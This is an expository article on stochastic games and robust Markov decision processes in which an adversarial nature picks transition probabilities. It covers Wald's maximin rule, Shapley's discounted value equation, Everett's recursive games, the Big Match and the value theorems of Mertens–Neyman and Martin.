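# Stochastic games against an adversarial nature: values, reachability and several players

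## What it means to play against nature

A stochastic game against an adversarial nature is a mathematical model of planning when the planner knows only roughly how the world works. The planner acts step by step, and after each action the world moves at random to a new condition. The planner knows limits on the probabilities of these moves but not the probabilities themselves, perhaps because they were estimated from a short record of observations. An imagined opponent, called nature, chooses the probabilities within those limits that are worst for the planner.

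The model combines two older ones. The opponent comes from game theory, starting with John von Neumann's 1928 paper on two-person games. The step-by-step planner comes from operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where the typical problem was managing an inventory over time.

### States, actions and strategies

A planner who knows the probabilities faces a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set $S$ of states (the conditions the world can be in), a finite set $A$ of actions and a starting state $s_0$. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each possible next state $s'$ add up to 1. The planner receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$ at each move. "Markov" refers to the one real restriction, that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A play is an endless sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$,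 with reward $r_t$ at step $t$.

A strategy, called a "policy" in much of the literature, is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history of states and actions so far, and it may randomise. A stationary strategy uses only the current state, and a pure strategy never randomises, so a pure stationary strategy is a table with one action per state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives practical reasons to prefer such tables. A rule that needs the entire past is hard to store, and a clinic would have trouble explaining to patients that a random number generator had picked their treatment. With known probabilities and discounted rewards (defined next), some pure stationary strategy is always optimal, but this can fail against nature.

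What counts as doing well depends on the objective. Under the discounted objective the planner adds up all rewards but gives later ones less weight, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at every step, that the whole process stops and pays nothing more. The reachability objective ignores rewards and asks for the probability of ever entering a set $T$ of target states. The long-run average objective is the average reward per step over unlimited play. In symbols, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value:

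$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad \Pr\big(s_t\in T \text{ for some } t\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t<n} r_t\Big].$$

The last formula uses the lower limit ($\liminf$), the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, because the average may not converge. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) uses the first and third of these forms and remarks that its results also hold with the upper limit.

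The choice of objective can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan earns 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing, while another earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever. At $\gamma=0.9$ the first plan has a discounted sum of about 6.5 and the second about 3.5, but their long-run averages are 0 and 1.

### Two meanings of "nature"

Two literatures use the phrase "game against nature" in nearly opposite senses. In the games that the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced under that name in 1985, nature has no aims. One player makes choices, the other tosses fair coins, and the question is whether the first can win with probability at least 1/2. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) summarises the main result, which is that these games capture exactly the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with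 an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Games of the same length against a clever opponent capture the same class, provided both sides see everything. Working out the answer is therefore as hard for games against coins as for games against an enemy, although the player can win far more against coins.

The other meaning comes from statistics. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated a statistician's problem as a two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The statistician picks a decision without knowing which probability distribution generated the data, the opponent picks the distribution, and the statistician's loss depends on both. Wald's rule, now usually called maximin, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is best; where the payoffs are losses, it becomes minimax. John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND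 Corporation memorandum that appeared in print in 1954, asked which axioms about rational choice single out this rule and which single out its rivals.

Treating nature as an adversary rather than as random can change which action is best. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (LaValle, 2020), part of a textbook on robot planning, gives an example in which a robot has three actions and nature has three possible moves. Under worst-case reasoning, the robot picks the first action, whose loss never exceeds 1. If the robot has gathered statistics that give nature's moves probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action is best, with an average loss of −1 (a gain). If most of the probability is instead on nature's second move, the first action is best again.

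The player with fixed odds is better called "chance", so that "nature" can refer to the opponent. In these games, nature picks the transition probabilities, and chance then draws the next state according to them.

### Why compute a worst case nobody believes in

People who use these models compute the worst case because it gives a guarantee, and few of them believe that nature is hostile. The uncertainty set is the set of transition probabilities that nature can choose from. If a strategy earns at least 10 against the worst member of this set, it earns at least 10 against every member, including the true one if the set contains it. The planner doesn't have to judge which members are more likely than others.

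The guarantee also applies to uncertainty sets built from data. If a statistical procedure produces sets that contain the true probabilities 95% of the time, then whenever a set contains them, the real payoff is at least the planner's worst-case value. As Grand-Clément notes, the strategy therefore achieves that value or better with probability at least 95%.

The standard complaint about playing against an adversarial nature is that it is too pessimistic. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's control strategy, so a plan that considers only the most damaging wind may be needlessly cautious. *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (LaValle, 2020) gives a starker example, in which a friend offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque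 for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. In the worst case the cash is worth 1 euro and the cheque nothing, so a maximin player takes the euro, even if the friend is rich and reliable.

The rival criteria all tend to favour the cheque. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely gives it an expected value of 500 euros. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe Hurwicz's rule, which weights the best and worst outcomes using a coefficient of optimism; any coefficient above 0.001 favours the cheque here. Savage's rule, from the same slides, minimises the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the payoff received and the best payoff available in that outcome. It also favours the cheque, whose largest regret is 1 euro, compared with 999 euros for the cash.

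The usual reply is that the planner controls how pessimistic to be by choosing the size of the uncertainty set. If the friend's record rules out a bounced cheque, that outcome does not belong in the set, and a maximin planner takes the 1,000 euros. If the set has only one member, the problem is an ordinary MDP. For a larger set, the planner can use a band around the estimated probabilities and make it narrower for transitions with more observations. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reports a statistical method that gives substantially tighter sets than the classical method of a separate interval for each probability, while keeping a probabilistic guarantee.

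An example in LaValle's *Model Definition* (2020) shows how much depends on the set of moves available to nature. A walker stands at 100 on the number line and wants to reach −1, 0 or 1. The walker moves 2 units per step, and nature then shifts the position by −1, 0 or 1. Walking left, the walker makes between 1 and 3 units of progress each time and cannot jump over the target, so arrival within 100 steps is certain. If the walker's step is cut to 1 and nature can shift the position by up to 2, nature can push the walker backwards for ever, and no strategy guarantees arrival. If those shifts are instead random and equally likely, the walker still has a positive probability of arriving.

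I think this reply is sound but incomplete, because it moves the difficulty to the choice of the set. LaValle's example is a sonar that occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. If the set includes that error, worst-case reasoning may treat the sensor as worthless, but if the set omits it, the performance is no longer guaranteed. The criterion also has faults that a well-chosen set doesn't cure. Abate and colleagues describe a model with two actions, the second always twice as likely as the first to lead to the rewarding state. In the worst case both probabilities are zero, so maximin ranks all strategies equally, although the second action is plainly better. They break the tie by choosing, among the strategies with the best worst case, one for which no other strategy does at least as well everywhere in the set and better somewhere. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under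 Model Uncertainty* (2026) moves further from Wald and closer to Savage by limiting the planner's loss, relative to the optimum, separately in every model.

### Who commits first: the value of a game

Write $f(\sigma,\tau)$ for the planner's expected payoff when the planner uses strategy $\sigma$ and nature uses strategy $\tau$. Two numbers describe the game:

$$\text{lower value}=\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau f(\sigma,\tau),\qquad \text{upper value}=\inf_\tau\sup_\sigma f(\sigma,\tau).$$

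Here sup and inf are the maximum and minimum or, when no strategy attains them, the levels that strategies can approach arbitrarily closely. The lower value is what the planner can guarantee when it commits to a strategy first and nature responds knowing that strategy. The upper value is the level to which nature can hold the planner when nature commits first and the planner responds knowing nature's strategy. Knowing the other side's strategy never hurts, so the lower value is never above the upper one. When the two are equal, it does not matter who commits first. The game is then called determined, and the common number is its value. A strategy that guarantees the value up to a small error $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal.

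Two roads lead to a town, and nature leaves exactly one of them passable. The planner gets a payoff of 1 for reaching the town and 0 otherwise.

| | Left road open | Right road open |
|---|---|---|
| Planner goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Planner goes right | 0 | 1 |

If nature moves second and sees which road the planner chose, it blocks that road and the planner gets through with probability 0. If nature moves first and the planner sees which road is blocked, the planner takes the open road and gets through with probability 1. With only pure strategies, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, so the game has no value.

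Now suppose both choose at once and can randomise. The planner goes left with probability $x$ and nature opens the left road with probability $q$, so the planner succeeds with probability $xq+(1-x)(1-q)$. At $x=1/2$ this equals 1/2 whatever $q$ is, so the planner can guarantee 1/2. At $q=1/2$ it equals 1/2 whatever $x$ is, so nature can hold the planner to 1/2. The value is therefore 1/2. The planner's guarantee holds even if nature knows that the planner will toss a coin, as long as nature does not see how the coin lands.

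Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to matrix games, in which two players with opposed interests each choose once from finitely many options. If both may randomise, the lower and upper values are equal, and each player has a randomised strategy that attains them. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this the central theorem of the subject. The result can fail when players have infinitely many options. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed such a game on the unit square, whose lower value is 1/3 and whose upper value is 3/7 even with randomisation. A game that goes on for ever also offers infinitely many strategies, so von Neumann's theorem alone does not guarantee that it has a value.

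### The robust MDP

A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ in place of the known probabilities $P$. The planner's problem is to find

$$\sup_{\sigma}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,P}[\text{payoff}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\sigma,P}$ is the expectation when the planner uses $\sigma$ and the transition probabilities are $P$. This is a lower value, and the definition by itself does not make it equal to the upper one. Take the two roads with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of just two members, "left open" and "right open". The planner can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin. In the reverse order nature must name one of the two members, the planner sees it, and the payoff is 1. The gap closes if $\mathcal{P}$ also contains the mixtures of its two members, since nature can then name the even mixture.

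In this formula nature is static and fixes $P$ once, so the planner can learn about it. Grand-Clément works through a model with the same structure as the two roads, in which the planner repeats the trip and each round trip takes two steps. At $\gamma=0.9$ the best stationary strategy is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees a discounted return of about 2.37. A planner with memory tosses a coin on the first trip, sees whether the road was open, and takes the open road from then on. This guarantees about 4.29, compared with 4.74 for a planner who knew the open road from the start.

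Latha and colleagues instead assume a dynamic nature, which may choose new probabilities at every step. Remembering which of the two roads was open yesterday then no longer helps the planner, because nature may open a different one today. Their nature also sees the planner's action before choosing, whereas in Abate and colleagues' model nature knows the planner's randomised strategy but not the action it produces. On the two roads, a planner who chooses by coin toss gets through half the time if nature can't see the result before choosing, and never if it can. Rectangularity conditions specify which of nature's choices are independent of one another.

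## Which stochastic games have a value, 1953 to 1998

Von Neumann's theorem covers games in which each player chooses once from a finite list. Between 1953 and 1998, mathematicians extended it, one objective at a time, to games that can go on for ever. In these games, a maximiser plays against a minimiser, which has actions of its own. A dynamic nature is a minimiser whose actions are the transition probabilities it may pick at each step.

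### Shapley's equation

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In state $s$, the maximiser picks an action $a$ and the minimiser simultaneously picks an action $b$. The minimiser pays the maximiser $r(s,a,b)$, chance draws the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, and both players see what happened. There are finitely many states and actions. If the minimiser has only one action in every state, the game is an MDP.

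Because strategies may use the whole history, nobody can write the whole game down as a finite matrix. Shapley looked one step ahead instead. Suppose the players already knew the value $v(s')$ of continuing from each state $s'$. Their choice in state $s$ would then be a matrix game, in which each entry is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of that matrix game should be $v(s)$ itself:

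$$v(s)=\operatorname*{val}_{a,b}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big]\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

The unknown $v$ appears on both sides of the equation. Let $T$ be the operation that takes any list of guesses $v$, one number per state, and returns the list of right-hand sides. A solution is a list that $T$ leaves unchanged.

The proof that there is exactly one solution starts with a fact about matrix games. If every entry of a matrix changes by at most $\delta$, the value changes by at most $\delta$, because each player can keep its old optimal mixture and lose no more than $\delta$ by doing so. Now take two lists $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. The matrices built from them contain the same rewards. Their continuation terms differ by $\gamma$ times an average of the differences $v(s')-w(s')$, which is at most $\gamma d$. Therefore

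$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

An operation that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction. There cannot be two different solutions, because $T$ would leave both unchanged and so would not shrink the distance between them. A solution exists because applying $T$ repeatedly to any starting list produces geometrically shrinking changes, so the lists converge. At $\gamma=0.9$, fifty rounds reduce the initial error to about half a per cent of its size.

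It remains to show that this solution is the value of the infinite game. Let the maximiser play, whenever it is in state $s$, an optimal mixture for the matrix game at $s$. Whatever the minimiser does, and however much it remembers, the expected value of $r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ given the history so far is at least $v(s_t)$. Multiply this inequality by $\gamma^t$ and add up the first $n$ steps. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

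$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<n}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^n v(s_n)\Big]\;\ge\;v(s_0).$$

The remaining term $\gamma^n v(s_n)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the maximiser can secure at least $v(s_0)$. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the minimiser can hold the payoff to at most $v(s_0)$. The game is therefore determined, and both players have optimal stationary strategies. The players may have to randomise, as at the two roads. If they take turns, each matrix has a single row or a single column, and pure stationary strategies are enough.

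In Shapley's own formulation, the game stops with some positive probability after every pair of actions, and there is no discount factor. Let $q$ be the smallest of these probabilities and $M$ the largest absolute value of any reward. Step $t$ takes place with probability at most $(1-q)^t$, so the expected total reward is at most $M+(1-q)M+(1-q)^2M+\dots=M/q$. The lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* derive this bound. If the stopping probability is $1-\gamma$ everywhere, step $t$ takes place with probability exactly $\gamma^t$, and the expected total is the discounted sum. If the stopping probability varies from state to state, the proof above still works with $1-q$ in place of $\gamma$.

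Everything here leans on $\gamma$ being below 1. *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* contains a small game in which the equation becomes useless without discounting:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $a$ now, play again | 0 for ever |
| Bottom | 1 for ever | $b$ now, play again |

Here $b$ lies between 0 and 1. The long-run average has value $b$, because the maximiser can guarantee at least $b$ by always playing bottom and the minimiser can guarantee at most $b$ by always playing right. But at $\gamma=1$ the condition on the limiting value no longer contains the rewards $a$ and $b$. It requires only that a number $c$ equal the value of the matrix with rows $(c,0)$ and $(1,c)$, which is true for every $c$ between 0 and 1.

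### Everett and the snowball

In 1957, Hugh Everett extended the theory to recursive games, which are not discounted. These games pay nothing until play reaches a final state, and then pay an amount that depends on that state. A reachability objective is the case that pays 1 at the target and 0 otherwise. Everett proved that every recursive game with finitely many states and actions has a value. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Recursive game* adds that each player can get close to this value with a stationary $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy.

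In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman show why the $\varepsilon$ is needed, using a game called hide-or-run that they adapted from a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau. One player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. The other has a single snowball. In each round, the first player chooses to hide or run while the second chooses to wait or throw.

| | Wait | Throw |
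|---|---|---|
| Hide | same situation again | gets home |
| Run | gets home | is hit |

A snowball thrown at a hidden runner is wasted, and the runner can then walk home safely.

Suppose the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the thrower throws in round $n$, the runner loses only after hiding in every earlier round and running in this one. This happens with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. If the thrower never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1, after $1/\varepsilon$ rounds on average. So the runner wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the runner likes, the value is 1.

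No strategy for the runner attains it. If a strategy never prescribes running while the thrower keeps waiting, the thrower can wait for ever and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability $p$. A thrower who knows the strategy can wait until that round, throw, and hit with probability $p$.

Impatience brings an optimal strategy back. If the runner has to win within $n$ rounds, the value is $n/(n+1)$, and the best plan is to run with probability $1/(n+1)$ when $n$ rounds remain. If instead a win loses value by a factor $\gamma$ with every round of delay, Shapley's equation becomes $v=1/(2-\gamma v)$. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the solution, which in the present notation is

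$$v=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

The value $v$ is about 0.76 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.91 at $\gamma=0.99$. The optimal probability of running is $1-v$, so it falls from 0.24 to 0.09 and tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The optimal strategies therefore converge to "always hide", which wins nothing against a thrower who waits.

Shapley's proof fails at its last step when $\gamma=1$. The only solution of the equation is then $v=1$, and the optimal choice in the corresponding matrix is to hide. A runner who always hides stays in a position worth 1 but never receives that payoff. The leftover term $v(s_n)$ no longer vanishes and can account for the entire value.

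The minimiser always has an optimal stationary strategy in a finite reachability game, while the maximiser may have only $\varepsilon$-optimal ones. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) states both facts as standard background. If the minimiser plays an optimal mixture in each state's matrix game, the probability that play has reached the target by step $n$, plus a leftover term, is at most $v(s_0)$. The leftover is never negative, so the probability alone is also at most $v(s_0)$. Having an optimal strategy helps the thrower little in hide-or-run, where the value is 1 and so every strategy is optimal for the minimiser.

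### Long-run averages when players take turns

The 1957 volume with Everett's paper also contained Sion and Wolfe's example of a game without a value, and Dean Gillette's paper on the long-run average payoff. Gillette's objective includes reachability as a special case. If play stays in the target once it gets there, and the payoff is 1 for each step in the target and 0 for each step elsewhere, then the long-run average is 1 if play reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't.

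Gillette showed that some classes of game have a value, and others added more classes. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp, in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), gave a convergent algorithm for solving irreducible games that never stop. In an irreducible game, play can get from any state to any other whatever the players do. No mistake is permanent, and the starting state doesn't affect the long-run average.

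The answer for turn-based games is more complete. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman showed in 1969 that in a finite turn-based game with a long-run average objective, both players have pure stationary optimal strategies. One proof extends an argument that Renault gives for a single player and credits to David Blackwell in 1962. For each $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted game has pure stationary optimal strategies, and a finite game has only finitely many pairs of them. The discounted payoff of each pair from a given state solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two different ratios can agree at only finitely many values of $\gamma$, so the ranking of the pairs stops changing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and a single pair is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. For fixed stationary strategies, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted payoff tends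 to the long-run average, so the same pair is also optimal for the average.

Even a lone planner may have no single strategy that is optimal for all long finite horizons. In one of Renault's examples, alternating forever between two states is optimal for every $\gamma$ near 1, but with a fixed finite horizon the planner should alternate for most of the game and leave three or four steps before the end.

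Because reachability is a special case, a turn-based version of hide-or-run would have optimal strategies for both sides. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, quote the result for reachability and parity objectives. In a parity objective, each state has a whole number, and the maximiser wins if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. If nature sees each of the planner's actions before replying, the game is turn-based, and if nature also has finitely many replies, the planner needs neither memory nor randomisation.

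The argument fails when players move simultaneously. Optimal strategies are then mixed, there are infinitely many mixed strategies, and the optimal probabilities can keep changing as $\gamma$ grows, as the runner's did.

### The Big Match

Gillette's paper also included the Big Match, a game that remained unsolved for a decade. Each player has two actions, and their choices matter in only one state.

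| | Minimiser plays left | Minimiser plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser stops | 1 in every round from now on | 0 in every round from now on |
| Maximiser continues | 0 this round, then play again | 1 this round, then play again |

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018), in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, describe the Big Match as a guessing game. The maximiser hides one or two pebbles in a hand, and the opponent guesses the number. The first time the maximiser hides a single pebble, the result of that round is repeated forever. They score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so the value 0 in their paper corresponds to 1/2 here.

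The minimiser can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. The maximiser can guarantee 1/2 if it knows the horizon, by stopping with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ rounds remain. It can also do so if it knows the discount factor, by stopping with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ in each round, which is 1/11 at $\gamma=0.9$. In both cases, the probability of stopping in the first round tends to zero as the horizon grows or the discount factor approaches 1.

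In unlimited play, no stationary strategy guarantees the maximiser more than 0. If the maximiser stops with a fixed positive probability each round, the minimiser can always play right, so the maximiser eventually stops and gets 0 from then on. If the maximiser never stops, the minimiser can always play left, and the maximiser gets 0 every round.

A clock alone doesn't help the maximiser. If its probability of stopping depends only on the round number, the minimiser can work out a round $N$ after which the maximiser has less than an $\varepsilon$ chance of stopping for the first time. The minimiser plays right in every round up to $N$, so that any stop earns 0, and left in every later round, so that continuing earns 0. The maximiser's long-run average is then at most $\varepsilon$.

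In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies that do work, by letting the maximiser react to what the minimiser has done. Let $m$ be the number of times the minimiser has played right so far, minus the number of times it has played left, and let $M$ be a whole number that the maximiser picks in advance. In each round the maximiser stops with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

The maximiser rarely risks stopping if the minimiser has mostly played right, because the maximiser has then been earning well. If the minimiser has mostly played left, the maximiser has earned little and is likely to stop, since there is a good chance that the minimiser will play left again at that stage. At $m=-M$ the maximiser stops for certain.

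Renault's proof gives the play a running score: 1 if the maximiser stopped against left, 0 if it stopped against right, and 1/2 if it has not stopped. The claim is that the expected score is always at least $M/(2(M+1))$, whatever the minimiser does. After one left, the strategy carries on as if $M$ were one smaller, and after one right as if $M$ were one larger. Assume the claim for the rounds that follow. If the minimiser's first move is left, the expected score is at least

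$$\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\Big)\frac{M-1}{2M}=\frac{M}{2(M+1)},$$

and if it is right, the expected score is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\Big)\frac{M+1}{2(M+2)}=\frac{M}{2(M+1)}.$$

The square in the stopping rule is what makes the two bounds agree, so the minimiser gains nothing from either move. While the maximiser continues, $m$ never falls below $-M$. Lefts can therefore outnumber rights by at most $M$, and the average reward during the wait cannot sink far below 1/2. Altogether the expected average over the first $T$ rounds is at least

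$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2T}.$$

With $M=99$ and 10,000 rounds this is about 0.49. A larger $M$ brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to do so.

The strategy depends on past play because a maximiser who ignores the past lets the minimiser play right without penalty while a stop is likely. Under Blackwell and Ferguson's rule, each right gives the maximiser a reward of 1 and also makes a stop less likely. This dependence is odd from the point of view of sunk costs. As Hansen and colleagues point out, one might conclude that the past should not matter, since the rewards already collected cannot change and the maximiser faces the same game in every round.

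The count $m$ can grow without limit, and for fifty years it was not known how much memory the maximiser needs. In the Big Match, finite memory is worthless without a clock, and it is still worthless with a clock if the maximiser updates the memory by a deterministic rule. Hansen and colleagues found that a clock and two memory states are enough if the update is random. Their maximiser divides the game into ever longer blocks and starts each one in a state where it is ready to stop. Each time the minimiser plays the move that would make stopping a mistake, the maximiser switches with a small fixed probability to a second state, in which it continues until the block ends.

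### Mertens and Neyman's theorem

The Big Match is an absorbing game, one in which all states but one are final. Elon Kohlberg proved in 1974 that every finite absorbing game has a long-run value. For games with several states that play can leave, no one at first had a candidate for the value. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg supplied one in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) by showing that $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value converges as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and that the average value of the $n$-step game converges to the same number.

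Their argument is algebraic. A pair of stationary strategies is optimal in the discounted game exactly when finitely many polynomial inequalities in the strategies, the values and $\lambda=1-\gamma$ hold. Near $\lambda=0$, a bounded function defined by such inequalities is a power series in some root of $\lambda$, so it cannot oscillate forever as $\lambda$ tends to 0. In hide-or-run, for example, the value is a series in the square root, $1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)=1-\sqrt\lambda+\lambda-\dots$. These series replace the ratios of polynomials that settled the turn-based case.

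The existence of a limit of values does not by itself give the infinite game a value, because the optimal strategy may change with every $\gamma$, and a player who does not know the horizon has to choose one strategy. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, announced the general theorem, whose full version had appeared the year before. In every game with finitely many states and actions, each player has for every $\varepsilon>0$ a single strategy that secures the limit up to $\varepsilon$, both in the infinite game and in every finite game longer than some number of steps $N$. A player therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing the horizon, as long as the horizon is long. Curtis Monash had independently reached a weaker version in a 1979 dissertation, in which $N$ may depend on the opponent's strategy.

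The strategy generalises Blackwell and Ferguson's. In Renault's presentation the maximiser pretends at each step that it is playing a discounted game, plays an optimal stationary strategy for that game, and then adjusts the pretended $\lambda$. To do this it keeps an account $d$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $v_\lambda$ for the discounted value multiplied by $\lambda$, the update is

$$d_{t+1}=\max\{d_1,\; d_t+r_t-v_{\lambda_t}(s_{t+1})+4\varepsilon\},$$

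and a fixed decreasing function turns the account into the next $\lambda$. Rewards above the current value raise the account and make the maximiser more patient. Poor rewards lower it and make the maximiser play for the short run. In the Big Match the optimal probability of stopping is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the maximiser stops more readily after a bad stretch, just as it does under Blackwell and Ferguson's rule.

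The proof has to show that changing $\lambda$ does not itself lose too much of the value. Bewley and Kohlberg's series gives the limit of the discounted values, and it also bounds how fast they move as $\lambda$ changes, tightly enough to keep the total loss from these changes small. Renault's version guarantees the limit value minus $8\varepsilon$ in all sufficiently long games.

This justifies a common shortcut for planners: solving a discounted game with $\gamma$ close to 1 and using its value as an estimate of the long-run average. However, a strategy that is optimal in the discounted game can do badly over unlimited play. In the Big Match, a stationary strategy that is optimal at $\gamma=0.999$ stops with probability about 1/1000 per round, and a minimiser who always plays right reduces its long-run average payoff to 0.

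### Martin's theorem and its limits

Each theorem so far deals with one way of turning an infinite play into a payoff. Blackwell (1996), in *Games with Infinitely Many Moves and Slightly Imperfect Information*, considers payoffs in general, starting from a theorem of Donald Martin. Martin proved in 1975 that in a game where the players take turns and see everything, one of them has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning plays is a Borel set. Borel sets are those built from conditions on finitely many moves by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Almost any objective one can write down is of this kind, including all those in the sections above. Blackwell asked whether the games still have values if the players choose simultaneously, from finite sets, and learn each other's choice right afterwards.

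Blackwell had proved that a value exists for open sets, which cover winning at some finite time, and for the next level up, which covers making something happen infinitely often. Vervoort (1996), in *Blackwell Games*, extended the proof by one more level. Martin settled the whole question in 1998.

His proof turns a game with simultaneous moves into a family of games in which the players take turns, one game for each number $c$. Payoffs are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. The first player claims that the position is worth at least $c$, and supports the claim by assigning a number to the position after each possible pair of moves, so that the matrix game with those entries has a value of at least $c$. The second player picks a pair with a nonzero entry, that entry becomes the new claim, and the game continues from the resulting position. The first player wins if the claims do not, in the long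 run, exceed the payoff. Both players see every move, so Martin's 1975 theorem applies and one of them has a winning strategy. If the first player has it, the maximiser of the original game can guarantee $c$ by playing optimally in each matrix game. If the second player has it, the minimiser can hold the maximiser to $c$ or arbitrarily close to it. The value of the original game is the number $c$ at which the winner changes. Each round of the new game applies Shapley's equation once, with claims in place of known continuation values.

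Maitra and Sudderth state the theorem for stochastic games with chance moves and a countable set of states. It shows that near-optimal strategies exist but does not describe their form. It also lacks the guarantee for all long finite games that Mertens and Neyman's theorem provides.

| Theorem | Payoff | States and actions | Strategies that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 1953 | discounted sum | finite, finite | stationary, optimal |
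| Everett, 1957 | paid on reaching a final state | finite, finite | stationary, $\varepsilon$-optimal |
| Liggett and Lippman, 1969 | long-run average, players take turns | finite, finite | pure stationary, optimal |
| Mertens and Neyman, 1981 | long-run average | finite, finite | with memory, $\varepsilon$-optimal |
| Martin, 1998 | any bounded Borel payoff | countable, finite | with memory, $\varepsilon$-optimal |

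All five assume that both players see the state, and the results change when the state is hidden. A finite state set matters less for discounted games than the table suggests, because the contraction argument needs only bounded rewards. It matters a good deal for long-run averages. With countably many states, even a single player's problem can have $n$-step averages and discounted values that converge to different limits.

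A game with infinitely many actions may have no value. Suppose both players name a whole number, and the maximiser gets 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. For any probabilities the maximiser chooses and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the minimiser can name a number that the maximiser's number exceeds with probability less than $\varepsilon$, so the lower value is 0. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that the upper value is 1. Discounting does not help, because the matrix game in Shapley's equation already has no value.

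Nature usually has infinitely many actions, because an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many probability vectors. This rarely prevents a discounted game from having a value. If the action sets are closed and bounded and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions, each one-step game has a value and Shapley's proof still works. This argument doesn't apply to Sion and Wolfe's game on the unit square, because its payoff is discontinuous.

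Even then, a game can fail to have a long-run average value. Guillaume Vigeral found the first example in 2013, and Renault presents a simpler variant of one by Bruno Ziliotto. This variant has a bad state that pays 0, a good state that pays 1, and two final states that pay 0 and 1 for ever. In the bad state only the maximiser acts. It picks a number $\alpha$, and play moves to the good state with probability $\alpha$ and to the final state worth 0 with probability $\alpha^2$. In the good state the minimiser picks $\beta$, and play returns to the bad state with probability $\beta$ and moves to the final state worth 1 with probability $\beta^2$. Picking a larger number gets a player out of the unfavourable state faster, but at a greater risk of permanent loss. When $\lambda=1-\gamma$ is small, both players would like to pick about $\sqrt\lambda$.

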